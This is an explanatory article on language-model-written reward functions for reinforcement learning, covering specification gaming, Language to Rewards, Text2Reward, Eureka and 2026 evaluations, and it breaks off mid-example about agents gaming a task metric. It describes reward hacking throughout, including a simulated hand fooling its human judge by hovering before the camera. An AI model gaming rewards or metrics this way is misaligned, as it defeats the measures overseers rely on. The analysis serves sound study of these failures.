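# Reward functions written as readable code by language models

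## What a reward function is and how it gets gamed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. The rule that computes this number is the reward function. People have mostly written reward functions by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write them, usually as short code that a person can read. Whether a person or a language model writes the function, the reward can rise steadily during training while the program being trained learns behaviour that nobody wanted.

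### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

A small grid world from the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains open-source test environments, is a convenient example. The agent, which is the program being trained, has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The state is everything that affects what happens next: where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is locked, closed or open. At each step the agent takes one of seven actions. It can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick something up or toggle an object such as the door; the other two actions, "drop" and "done", have no use in this task. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and training should produce a good one.

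After every action, the environment returns a new state and a reward. In this world, the reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an agent that succeeds at step 25 of an allowed 250 receives 0.91. The reward for failure is 0. The Farama Foundation's *Unlock*, a simpler task, uses the same rule.

The agent does not maximise the next reward, however. It maximises the return, a running total in which later rewards count for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard definition of the return from time t:

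Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. The choice of γ greatly affects how much later rewards count. A reward of 1 on the twentieth action, discounted to the start, is worth 0.83 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.014 when γ is 0.8.

### Sparse rewards and shaping

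A reward given only at the goal matches the task exactly but is hard to learn from. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If the shortest solution takes twelve actions and the agent picks from seven at each step, it will produce that exact sequence about once in 14 billion attempts. Longer routes also succeed, so the real odds are far better, but they worsen quickly as the grid grows. Every attempt scores zero until the first success, so the learning algorithm can't rank a near miss above an attempt in which the agent never left the corner. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and the Farama Foundation says sparsity is why classical methods struggle with the key-and-door task.

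The usual remedy is shaping: the designer adds smaller rewards along the way. For the grid world a first attempt might look like this.

```
def reward(at_goal, door_just_opened, steps, max_steps):
    goal_term = 1 - 0.9 * steps / max_steps if at_goal else 0
    door_term = 0.1 if door_just_opened else 0
    return goal_term + door_term
```

Each named term is a reward component. The door component adds 0.1 every time the agent opens the door, which it must do to reach the goal. But the toggle action also closes an open door, so the agent can keep collecting reward by closing and reopening it.

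Suppose the agent first opens the door at step 10 and could reach the goal at step 15, with 250 steps allowed and a discount factor γ of 0.99. Discounted to the moment the door opens, walking to the goal is worth about 1.0, while standing in place and working the door until time runs out is worth about 4.6. An algorithm that correctly maximizes discounted reward will therefore keep working the door. If γ is 0.8 instead, the goal is worth more, at about 0.41 compared with 0.28 for the door, even though the reward code is the same.

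### Specification gaming

An agent that opens and shuts a door forever is an example of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many papers call it reward hacking. The problem is a gap between the reward and the intended task, and the learning algorithm may be working perfectly.

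*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from a proxy reward, which the agent maximises. It formally defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The shaped reward above is hackable because switching from walking to the goal to working the door raises the proxy return from 1.0 to 4.6 and lowers the true return from nearly 1 to 0.

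The best-known real case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) used the score as the reward, on the assumption that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players without having to finish the race.

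Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behavior to faulty reward shaping. The targets were meant to guide players along the course, but shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless the designer uses a particular form, potential-based shaping, that prevents this. Their second example involves no intermediate reward. A robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. To prevent this, the reward would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face align with the top of the blue block. These conditions are easy to overlook before seeing the flipped block.

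Gaming also depends on how good the learning algorithm is. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit, while a weaker one that misses it learns something closer to what the designer meant. A reward function that worked well in one training run may therefore still contain a loophole.

### Two failures that are not gaming

Reward code sometimes fails to run. It may refer to a variable that does not exist or add two lists of different lengths, and training stops with an error. Other reward code runs but teaches the agent nothing. For example, a bonus for standing next to the goal does not help an agent that has never got through the door that leads to it. Rewards written by language models can have either fault. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that has a language model propose many candidate rewards and keeps the best. It reports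 that a first attempt may fail to run, and that one that runs may still do badly at the task.

Distinguishing these cases from gaming requires a task metric, which measures success separately from the reward, such as the share of attempts that reach the goal. When a reward teaches nothing, both the reward and the task metric stay flat. When an agent games the reward, the reward climbs while the task metric stalls or falls. But an agent that has learned to open the door once and has not yet found the goal also shows a rising reward and no successes, and it may only need more training. Someone has to watch a rollout, a recorded run of the policy, to tell which is happening.

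The task metric can itself be a poor stand-in for what people want, as the score in CoastRunners was.

### Reward code and learned reward models

The main alternative to writing a reward is to train one. A learned reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of behaviour a numerical score. People (or another model) compare two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and say which they prefer. Training adjusts the network so that its scores predict those choices, commonly through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that A is preferred is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. This approach is attractive because, as Krakovna and colleagues observe, it is often easier to judge whether an outcome is right than to specify it in advance.

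Agents also game learned reward models. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand, meant to grasp an object, that learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the person judging the video thought it was grasping the object. The reward model was a neural network, so nobody could correct the fault by editing a line of code. The remedy is more human feedback, which may or may not solve the problem. In the grid-world code above, by contrast, the fault is in `door_term`, and the fix is to give that bonus only once.

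Code is not necessarily harder to game. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about programs that check mathematical answers or run tests on software. A checker that looks only at the final answer also rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning, though people often assume that such programs are robust because they are objective.

Readers can miss a fault in a reward function even when the code is readable. Ma and colleagues print a sample reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. It has three components: a rotation reward with weight 0.5, a distance reward with weight 0.3, and an "angular velocity penalty" with weight 0.2, which the code subtracts. The penalty applies once the object's rotation speed passes 0.5, and its size before weighting is e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)). Just above the threshold, it takes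 0.2 off the reward, but at a speed of 1.5 it takes off only about 0.001. The penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, the reverse of what its name suggests, so anyone who read the names and skipped the arithmetic would misunderstand what the code rewards. Ma and colleagues present this component as an example of how their system improves a reward, and it may well have done no harm in training.

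### How people design rewards

Language models are replacing a fairly haphazard craft. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the previous year. Of these, 22 (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, and 15 had used shaping. The most common way to check a reward function was to watch the agent after training had finished, which 18 respondents did.

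Ma and colleagues cite this survey for the 92% and for a second figure, that 89% of respondents called their rewards sub-optimal. The first figure is correct. The second does not appear in the survey's results. Booth and colleagues asked whether respondents had seen sub-optimal behaviour after training, and allowed more than one answer:

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Yes: the agent exploited a loophole, so I changed the reward | 7 |
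| Yes: performance reached a plateau, so I changed the reward | 13 |
| Yes: performance reached a plateau, so I changed the algorithm or its settings | 11 |
| No | 4 |

The 89% figure probably comes from the 31 of 35 answers that were some form of yes, but that counts answers rather than people. Four respondents answered no, so at most 20 of the 24 (83%) can have said yes. Each yes also describes a problem that the respondent then tried to fix, so the answers do not show what anyone thought of the finished reward. For specification gaming, the more relevant result is that 7 of the 24 respondents (about 29%) had caught an agent exploiting a loophole, though plateaus were more common.

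Booth and colleagues also observed 30 people, most of them doctoral students, who each had an hour to train an agent in a grid world with food and water in different corners. The agent should eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward function was just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Yet 53% of participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that for some placement of food and water, the best policy under their reward did worse than the best policy under the true one. One participant gave the agent 0.3 for every step it was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

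This is the same mistake as with the door, because a small reward that the agent can collect forever outweighs a large one that takes effort to reach. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations by how good each was in itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Nearly all participants also shaped their rewards, although every algorithm on offer could learn this task without shaping.

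Another weakness of trial and error is that it tests a reward function with only one training set-up. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions in the same grid world and found that the ranking under a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking under 0.8 (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order). A designer who picks the reward function that trains best may therefore get one that suits the training settings more than the task.

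Human designers run into loopholes fairly regularly, so one question is how often agents game rewards that a language model writes. Another is whether readable code makes the gaming easier to find and repair. The grid-world study is discouraging on this second question, because its reward was just four numbers, which is about as readable as a reward can be, and 16 of the 30 participants still got them wrong.

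## Having a language model draft the reward

A designer using a language model to write a reward first has to decide how much of it the model may write. In Language to Rewards (2023), people write the reward terms in advance and the model picks among them and fills in target values, while in Text2Reward (2023) the model writes the whole function. Both systems used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and both teams tested them mainly on simulated robots.

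### Language to Rewards: filling in a template

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) observe that language models can describe a movement in words but do badly at producing motor commands, which rarely appear in their training text. Rewards are closer to language because, like an instruction such as "sit down", they describe an outcome. The system therefore uses two prompts to have GPT-4 turn the instruction into a reward.

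The first prompt contains a form that GPT-4 fills in for the requested behaviour. For a four-legged robot, the blanks cover the height and tilt of the torso, the direction it faces or how fast it turns, and where it goes or how fast it moves. Optional lines describe how each foot lifts, stretches or steps. The prompt also gives facts about the robot, such as its torso height, which is about 0.3 metres when it stands on four feet and 0.65 metres when it stands on two.

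The second prompt gives GPT-4 the completed form and a short list of functions, each of which sets the targets for some reward terms. GPT-4 has to express the form as calls to these functions. It may not invent new functions or work out the positions of objects for itself. When the instruction was to turn on a faucet with a robot hand, one of its answers contained these two calls:

```
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "faucet_handle")
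set_joint_fraction_reward("faucet", 1)
```

The first call rewards the robot for bringing its palm close to the handle, and the second for turning the faucet until it is fully open.

Behind the calls is a reward of fixed form:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · n(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here s is the state and a is the action. Each term i has a residual rᵢ, which measures how far the robot is from a target ψᵢ. For a torso at height h, the residual is h − ψ. The function n turns the residual into a penalty that is smallest when the residual is zero (Yu and colleagues square it), and the weight wᵢ sets how much the term counts. Because every term is a penalty, the reward is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the robot meets every target. This rules out repeatable bonuses like the one for opening the door in the grid world.

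The paper by Yu and colleagues is inconsistent about who sets the weights of the reward terms. In the main text, the language model sets them, but according to the appendix, the researchers chose them and the model can only change targets or switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. The functions in the prompt are consistent with the appendix, since none of them accepts a weight.

These weights don't appear in GPT-4's code, but they can matter a good deal. Suppose the robot is on all fours and the user asks it to stand upright, with its torso at 0.65 metres and pitched up by 90 degrees. Its height is off by 0.35 metres, which gives a penalty of 0.12 at the default weight of 1.0, and its pitch is off by 1.57 radians, which gives a penalty of 1.48 at the default weight of 0.6. The robot therefore has about twelve times as much to gain from tilting as from rising.

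Language to Rewards passes the reward to a planner instead of training a policy. The planner uses model predictive control. At each step, it simulates what would happen next, finds a short sequence of actions with a high total reward, applies the first action and then plans again. The user sees the result right away and can correct it in words. In one session, the user needed four instructions to get the four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. In the last one, the user had to explain that a moonwalk means walking backward while the feet swing as if moving forward.

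### How well the template worked

Yu and colleagues tested the system in simulation on the four-legged robot, which has 12 joints, and on a robot arm with a humanlike hand, which has 27 degrees of freedom in total. The four-legged robot had nine tasks, such as facing the sunrise, rolling over and standing on two feet. The arm had eight, such as lifting an object, opening a drawer and turning on the faucet. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten rewards, and the planner ran each of them 50 times, for 8,500 runs in all.

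The main baseline was Code as Policies, an earlier method in which the language model writes a program from ready-made robot skills, without using a reward. Language to Rewards handled 90% of the tasks and the baseline 50%. The paper's overall pass rate counts a task as solved if the best of N generated programs solves it, so a user would get that result only by trying several programs and having a way to tell which one worked. Language to Rewards had a clearly higher success rate than the baseline on 11 of the 17 tasks and a similar one on the other six.

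The baseline was also fairly weak. Its only movement skills for the arm were moving the palm to a position, opening the hand and closing it, which leave few ways to turn a faucet. A richer set of skills would probably have narrowed the gap.

In a second comparison, Yu and colleagues removed the step in which GPT-4 first describes the motion in words, so it wrote the function calls straight from the instruction. It then often left out intermediate steps. For the drawer, it rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle, and for the faucet it produced only the second of the two calls above. Such a reward leaves the planner with much the same problem as a sparse one. Describing the motion first seems to have made GPT-4 less likely to skip a step.

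The system also pushed and grasped objects with a real robot arm, but only after Yu and colleagues added a hand-written reward term that penalises high speeds. In simulation, the planner had found movements too fast for the real hardware.

### Text2Reward: writing the whole function

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 far more freedom by having it write an ordinary Python function that takes the robot's action, reads whatever it needs from the environment and returns a numerical reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy with this function.

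To write such a function, GPT-4 needs a description of what the environment contains. The prompt gives this description as Python classes, a format common in the training data of language models. One class lists the objects in the scene, such as two cubes and a robot. Another lists the information about the robot that the code can read, such as its gripper position and whether it has grasped a given object. Comments give the units and shape of each variable. Experts who know the simulator write this description once, and it then works for many tasks.

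The prompt also lists the usual components of a reward for this kind of task, such as the distance from the gripper to the object and a penalty on large actions. It describes helper functions for calculations that are easy to get wrong, including 3D rotations. It also includes a tip for GPT-4 that a reward with stages, written as nested if-else statements, can make training more stable.

In one version of the system, GPT-4's prompt also includes an example from a library of instructions paired with reward functions that are known to work. A separate model picks the example whose instruction is most similar to the new one. Xie and colleagues leave out the expert's solution to the current task so that GPT-4 cannot copy it.

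The last step is to run the code. If it crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again until the code runs. Xie and colleagues generated 100 functions without an example and 100 with one, and checked them by hand. On the first attempt, 87% of the functions generated without an example ran correctly, compared with 90% of those generated with one. Most of the errors came from misusing the environment description, for example by reading a property from the wrong kind of object or inventing one that doesn't exist. Giving GPT-4 the error messages reduced the error rate from about 10% to near zero. This check only tests whether the code runs, so a reward that teaches the wrong behaviour can still pass.

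### What Text2Reward achieved

Xie and colleagues trained policies on 17 manipulation tasks, ten from the MetaWorld benchmark and seven from the ManiSkill2 benchmark. Both benchmarks come with reward functions that experts had tuned by hand. On 13 of the tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards did about as well as those trained on the expert rewards, or better, in final success rate and learning speed. On four tasks, they did better on one of these measures.

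Xie and colleagues tuned the training settings for the expert rewards and reused them for the generated ones, which gave the expert rewards an advantage. Booth and colleagues found that how well a reward works depends on such settings, so some generated rewards might have done better with settings tuned for them.

The comparison is also less independent than it looks. GPT-4 wrote the published reward for lifting a cube with an example in its prompt, and the result closely follows the expert reward for a related task, picking up a cube and moving it to a target. Both rewards add 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, and both use the same distance formula. GPT-4's reward for the second task, in turn, has the same constants as the expert's lifting reward. For each task, the example was almost certainly the expert code for the other. Adapting an expert's code to a related task is useful, but easier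 than writing a reward from scratch. The ten MetaWorld tasks are unaffected because GPT-4 worked on them without an example.

The other test used two simulated walking robots, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. No expert rewards existed for the six behaviours that Xie and colleagues wanted, so they watched 100 rollouts of each behaviour and agreed on which had succeeded.

| Robot | Behaviour | Success rate |
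|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Move forward | 100% |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99% |
| Hopper | Back flip | 100% |
| Ant | Move forward | 94% |
| Ant | Lie down | 98% |
| Ant | Wave leg | 95% |

These figures are impressive, but the people who built the system judged the results, and they could interpret a short instruction generously. The printed reward for the back flip, for example, includes the absolute speed at which the foot joint turns, which is the same in either direction, and no term measures which way the body rotates. Either the training happened to produce backward flips or the judges were not strict about direction. "Lie down" was also ambiguous, because it does not specify which way up the robot should be. Text2Reward can revise its code when a user comments on a video, and in this case a comment resolved the ambiguity.

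### A generated reward, line by line

The reward that GPT-4 wrote for lifting a cube without an example is short enough to go through in full. The instruction was to pick up the cube and lift it by 0.2 metres. With shorter names and new comments, the function comes to this:

```
def reward(hand, cube, goal_height, grasped, action):
    r = -0.4 * distance(hand, cube)        # penalty while the hand is away from the cube
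    r += 0.2 * grasped                     # bonus for every step spent holding the cube
    r -= 0.4 * abs(cube.z - goal_height)   # penalty while the cube is too low or too high
    if cube.z >= goal_height:              # if the cube is at the goal height or above it,
        r += 0.1 * (cube.z - goal_height)  # add a bonus that grows as it rises further
    r -= 0.01 * length(action)             # small penalty on large movements
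    return r
```

Most of this is sensible. It rewards the hand for approaching the cube, then grasping it, then raising it. But the bonus near the end is odd. According to a comment in the original, it keeps the cube at the goal height, but the bonus is zero at exactly that height. Above that height, it cancels only a quarter of the penalty for being too high.

GPT-4's reward also sets the target height slightly too low. The variable `cube.z` is the height of the cube's centre, and the cube is 4 centimetres wide, so its centre is already 2 centimetres above the table before the lift. After a lift of 20 centimetres, the centre should be at 22. The expert's reward adds half the cube's width and counts the lift as complete once the centre reaches 22 centimetres. GPT-4's version compares the centre's height with 20 centimetres, and its reward peaks there. A policy that maximised this reward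 would hold the cube 2 centimetres too low and fail the expert's test every time.

Being at 22 centimetres lowers the reward by only 0.006 per step compared with being at 20, so a policy that is slightly off might pass anyway. The code runs without errors, and its names and comments don't reveal the problem. To notice it, a reviewer would have to know where the simulator measures the cube's position. The version that GPT-4 wrote with an example gets the height right.

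### Templates and free-form code compared

Free-form code can express rewards that Language to Rewards cannot. Language to Rewards always adds up its terms in the same way, so the reward cannot change from one stage of a task to the next, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation. Its terms also treat each object as a single point. This is good enough for an apple but not for pushing an office chair, where it matters which part of the surface the robot touches.

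Xie and colleagues tested how much this hurts performance. They adapted the Language to Rewards prompt to their own set-up, in which a learning algorithm replaces the planner, and it worked on only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks. They also took expert rewards for six tasks and removed the if-else statements, leaving a plain sum of terms. These simplified rewards did about as well as the ones GPT-4 wrote without an example on the three easier tasks, but failed on the three harder ones.

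This is reasonable evidence that stages help, but it probably overstates how much. An expert who knew from the start that only a sum was allowed would have chosen different terms and weights. The template that did poorly in these experiments was also designed for a planner, which needs less guidance than a policy that starts from random behaviour.

Templates are much easier to review than free-form code. The faucet reward has two lines, and a reviewer can compare each with the instruction. The only possible errors in those lines are a wrong target, a missing term or an unnecessary one. A reviewer who pictures the movement can easily see that the drawer reward lacks a term for approaching the handle. With free-form code, the reviewer has to check the signs, units, weights and order of the conditions for every new task.

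The published reward for opening a cabinet door contains a fault that is easy to miss. GPT-4 wrote the reward without being given an example, and it adds 1.0 at every step in which the door is not moving. This was presumably meant to make the robot keep the door still once it was open, but the code never checks whether the door is open. A robot that does nothing therefore also collects the 1.0, and would lose it by starting to open the door. In the expert's version, the terms for stillness apply only after the door has passed its target. The fault may not prevent learning, since an open door still earns more than a closed one, and Xie and colleagues name this task as one on which generated rewards led to faster learning than the expert's.

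The template depends on its hand-made part being right, and a reviewer who reads only the generated calls has to take that part on trust. In Language to Rewards, that part contains several slips. One line of the prompt describes the function that sets an object's height as controlling its "orientation". Another names the back feet "rear_left" and "rear_right", but the prompt's sample code uses "back_left" and "back_right". In the published list of terms, the formulas for an object's height and its horizontal position are swapped. These may be only typos, and GPT-4 evidently coped with the ones in the prompt. But a real error in a shared term would affect every task that used it and would not appear in the generated code.

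On the other hand, people need to check the shared terms only once. For a robot that will perform hundreds of similar tasks, a well-tested set of terms is probably safer. Free-form code, which Eureka also uses, makes more sense for tasks nobody has foreseen, as long as someone tests the result.

### Newer models

These results all date from the GPT-4 era, and the quality of the drafts depended heavily on the model. When Xie and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the openly available Llama 2 and Code Llama, the resulting policies did worse on most of the MetaWorld tasks.

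More recently, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested three current models on two grid worlds in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. One is a key-and-door task on an 8×8 grid, and in the other the agent searches a corridor. The prompt described every action and variable and included warnings about common mistakes. Each model wrote ten reward functions per task, and each function was used to train one agent. The table gives the average success rate at the end of training for one-shot generation, in which the model's first reward function is used without revision.

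| Model | Key and door | Key corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 62.7% |

In separate runs without shaping, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time on the first task and 11.7% on the second. With rewards that Wang, Tang and colleagues designed by hand, the rates were 100% and 29.2%. So current models can match a human designer on one of these tasks and do better on the other, at least when the prompt is thorough.

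The drafts split sharply into good and bad, which the averages don't show. Haiku's 79.2% has a standard deviation of 41.8 points, almost the largest possible for that average. A spread like this would result if eight of the ten rewards trained a nearly perfect agent and the other two trained one that never succeeded. Opus 5's figures on the same task fit nine good drafts and one bad one.

None of the first drafts in this test misused the interface, whereas about one in ten of GPT-4's functions did in 2023. The grid worlds are simpler than a robot simulator, so the models may account for only part of the improvement. The prompt also mattered, since with a more basic one, some of Haiku's rewards used the wrong action numbers or undocumented variables. Haiku's average success rate on the key-and-door task with that prompt was 58.3%, but with so few drafts, the difference between prompts could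 be due to chance.

Wang, Tang and colleagues also used the basic prompt with Haiku on other tasks, where the generated reward sometimes lowered the success rate. In a small world with lava to avoid, agents succeeded 38.2% of the time with the generated reward and 64.4% without shaping. On a simulated arm with two joints, the generated reward raised success from 65.0% to 77.0%, about the same rate as with a reward designed by hand. On an arm with seven joints, it made almost no difference.

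Newer systems have also taken over more of the work around the reward. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can do the job of a robotics engineer. It comes from a different group than Eureka. In one family of tasks, models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 receive recordings of human movement and have to set up everything needed to train a humanoid robot to imitate them, including the reward function, the data and the design of the network. The score measures how closely the trained robot follows the movements, so a good result may have little to do with the reward. Neither this benchmark nor the grid-world study repeats the robot tasks from 2023, so neither shows how much better a current model would do on them.

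Drafting a reward for a long task in one piece may remain difficult. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such functions tend to become very complex and then need either human feedback or extensive search, and it proposes splitting the task into short subtasks. The paper is arguing for a competing method, but the split between good and bad drafts supports its claim about search. Wang, Tang and colleagues took five generated rewards for the key-and-door task and trained five agents on each. They attribute 96% of the variation in success to which reward the agent had (95% interval 66% to 100%) and almost none to luck in training. For the corridor task, the estimate was 50%, with an interval from 0% to 90%. On the key-and-door task, then, asking the model for another draft would often fix a bad reward, and retraining on the same draft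 would mostly be wasted effort.

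## Searching over many candidate rewards

If most first drafts of a reward are good and a few are useless, one solution is to ask the language model for many drafts, train a policy on each and keep the one that works best. Eureka, published by Ma and colleagues in 2023, automates this. It also gives the language model a record of how the best draft did in training and asks for improved versions. Eureka selects drafts only by their scores on the task metric, so the quality of that metric limits how well this kind of search can work.

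### How Eureka works

The prompt to GPT-4 contains a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and part of the simulator's source code. A script extracts only the code that defines what the policy can observe and do, leaving out any existing reward. Nobody has to write a description of the environment, as Text2Reward requires, or a set of reward terms, as Language to Rewards requires. The prompt also includes a few general tips and an instruction to return each reward component separately as well as the total.

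GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently. Some of them crash, but the chance that all of them do shrinks quickly as the number of functions grows. If half of all functions crashed, all 16 would crash in about one batch out of 65,000. On every task in the paper, at least one of the first 16 ran.

Eureka trains one policy on each working reward function and scores the policy with the task metric, which Ma and colleagues call the fitness function. The prompt includes the values that policies achieve on this metric but never its formula. Eureka then gives GPT-4 the reward function whose policy scored highest, along with a reward reflection, a short text that lists the value of every reward component and of the task metric at about ten points during training.

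The prompt also includes guidance on how to read these numbers. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component barely changes, the learning algorithm cannot optimise it as written, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should shrink it. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions of the winner, a step that Ma and colleagues call mutation. Only the latest winner and its reflection stay in the prompt.

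After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward function found in any round. It runs this whole search five times per task, starting from scratch each time, because a single search can get stuck improving a mediocre reward function from an early round.

Each search produces five rounds of 16 reward functions, or 80 in total, and five searches per task bring that to 400. Across the paper's 29 tasks, that means up to 11,600 training runs. This is practical only because the simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors, which speeds up training by as much as a thousandfold. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors, so the five searches for a task could occupy that machine for most of a week.

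Each candidate gets only one training run to save time, so luck can affect the ranking. The size of this effect probably depends on the task, as it did in the grid worlds of Wang, Tang and colleagues.

### What the edits look like

One published search trained a humanoid to run. The reward in its second round was e^v + e^h, where v is forward speed and h is torso height. The reflection showed that the speed component climbed from 1 to 204 during training, while the posture component stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that posture had little influence. It changed the two components to e^(v/5) and e^(h/10) and added a penalty on large actions, and the task metric rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

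GPT-4's explanation of this edit is only half right. It described dividing h by 10 as a way to balance the posture component, but that change alone reduces posture's effect on the reward. Raising the torso by 10 centimetres now adds about 0.01 to the reward, down from 0.34. Posture gained influence relative to speed only because the speed component shrank far more. At 5 metres per second, posture's relative influence is now about nine times as large.

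Ma and colleagues illustrate the main kinds of edit with the reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. With shorter names, the first version came to this:

```
rotation = exp(-20 * rot_diff)
distance = min_distance
total = rotation + distance
```

After several edits it had become this:

```
rotation = exp(-30 * rot_diff)
distance = clamp(exp(-10 * min_distance), 0, 1)
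spin = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5)) if speed > 0.5 else 0
total = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * spin
```

Here `rot_diff` is zero when the object is aligned with the target, and `min_distance` is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip.

The first edit changes a constant from 20 to 30, which concentrates the rotation reward near the target. Before weighting, the reward falls from 0.71 to 0.60 for an object 30 degrees off, and from 0.05 to 0.01 for one 90 degrees off.

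The second edit changes the form of the distance component and corrects a mistake. The first version added the distance itself to the reward, so the hand got more reward for keeping its fingertips away from the object. The new version gives 1 at zero distance and 0.37 at 10 centimetres. The clamp has no effect, because the exponential of a negative number already lies between 0 and 1.

The third edit adds an "angular velocity penalty" that fades as the object spins faster. A related search shows how such a term can be kept. In it, GPT-4 started from a reward with only the rotation component and added a similar penalty, with a threshold of 5 and a constant of 10. This penalty is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and below 0.01 at 5.5, so it affects only a narrow band of speeds. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 consecutive successes. The penalty may have helped, but with only one training run per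 candidate, the gain could also be luck.

These edits leave another weakness in the formula. The simulator represents an orientation with four numbers, and changing the sign of all four gives the same orientation. The formula for `rot_diff` treats the two versions as opposites, so a perfectly aligned object can earn almost no rotation reward. How often this happens depends on which signs the simulator produces. The search can still select a reward function with this fault, because a candidate only has to beat the others.

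### How well Eureka did

Nine of the 29 tasks are standard Isaac Gym tasks, including balancing a pole, flying a quadcopter and running. The other 20, from a second collection, require two robot hands to cooperate, for example to open a bottle or throw an object from one hand to the other. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's reward functions with the ones that the researchers who built the tasks had written for them. They also trained policies directly on the task metric, a baseline they call Sparse.

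The headline result is that Eureka outperformed the human reward on 83% of the tasks, but that figure appears to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%.

The second headline figure is an average improvement of 52%. It rests on a normalised score:

(Eureka − Sparse) ÷ |Human − Sparse|

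If training on the metric itself scores 2, the human reward 6 and Eureka 8, Eureka's normalised score is 1.5, or 50% better than the human reward. This score can become very large when the human reward barely improves on training with the metric. One generated reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Even so, a few tasks can account for much of the result. For example, if eight tasks reached the limit and the other 21 exactly tied with the human reward, the average improvement would be 55%.

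The training settings were tuned for the human rewards, which puts Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka could test hundreds of reward functions on the same metric used for the comparison. Each final reward function got five new training runs, so a lucky run during the search does not carry over into the results, though any flaw in the metric still affects them.

Eureka also did much better than Language to Rewards on the harder tasks, even after its first round, when both methods had written the same number of reward functions. Ma and colleagues built the Language to Rewards baseline themselves, using parts of the human-written rewards where they could. They gave all the baseline's terms equal weight, which may have hurt its performance.

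Two further experiments support the design of the search. In the first, with a budget of 32 reward functions, two rounds of 16 did better than 32 first drafts on both collections, so revising a good draft helped more than generating extra ones. In the second, leaving the reward components out of the reflection and keeping only the task metric lowered the average normalised score by 28.6%. This figure covers only the nine Isaac tasks and averages over separate searches instead of taking the best one. The loss was larger on tasks with more complex robots, where a single success figure gives little clue about which part of the reward is at fault.

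The search can also start from a human-written reward. In one task, two hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. Policies trained with the human-written reward succeeded 11% of the time, and one round of revision raised this to 91%. The revision mainly changed the weights. When both hands are in position, the revised reward makes bringing the spout closer to the bucket about 17 times as valuable as before, relative to keeping the right hand's fingers on the kettle handle.

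### Gaming the reward and gaming the task metric

Eureka runs two optimisation processes at once. The learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the reward, and the search changes the reward function to raise the task metric. The search usually discards reward functions that can be gamed, because the resulting policies score badly on the metric. But it keeps a reward function if the resulting policy scores well by exploiting a flaw in the metric itself.

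Suppose a robot has to put a block into a bucket. The metric counts a success when the centre of the block is within 20 centimetres of the centre of the bucket. The bucket is 24 centimetres wide and the block 6, so a block leaning against the outside is only 15 centimetres from the centre and counts too. A language model proposes three rewards:

```
reward_a = 1 if new_touch else 0
reward_b = -distance(hand, block) + 2 * lifted + 5 * in_bucket
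reward_c = -distance(block, bucket)
```

With invented but plausible numbers, training might turn out like this:

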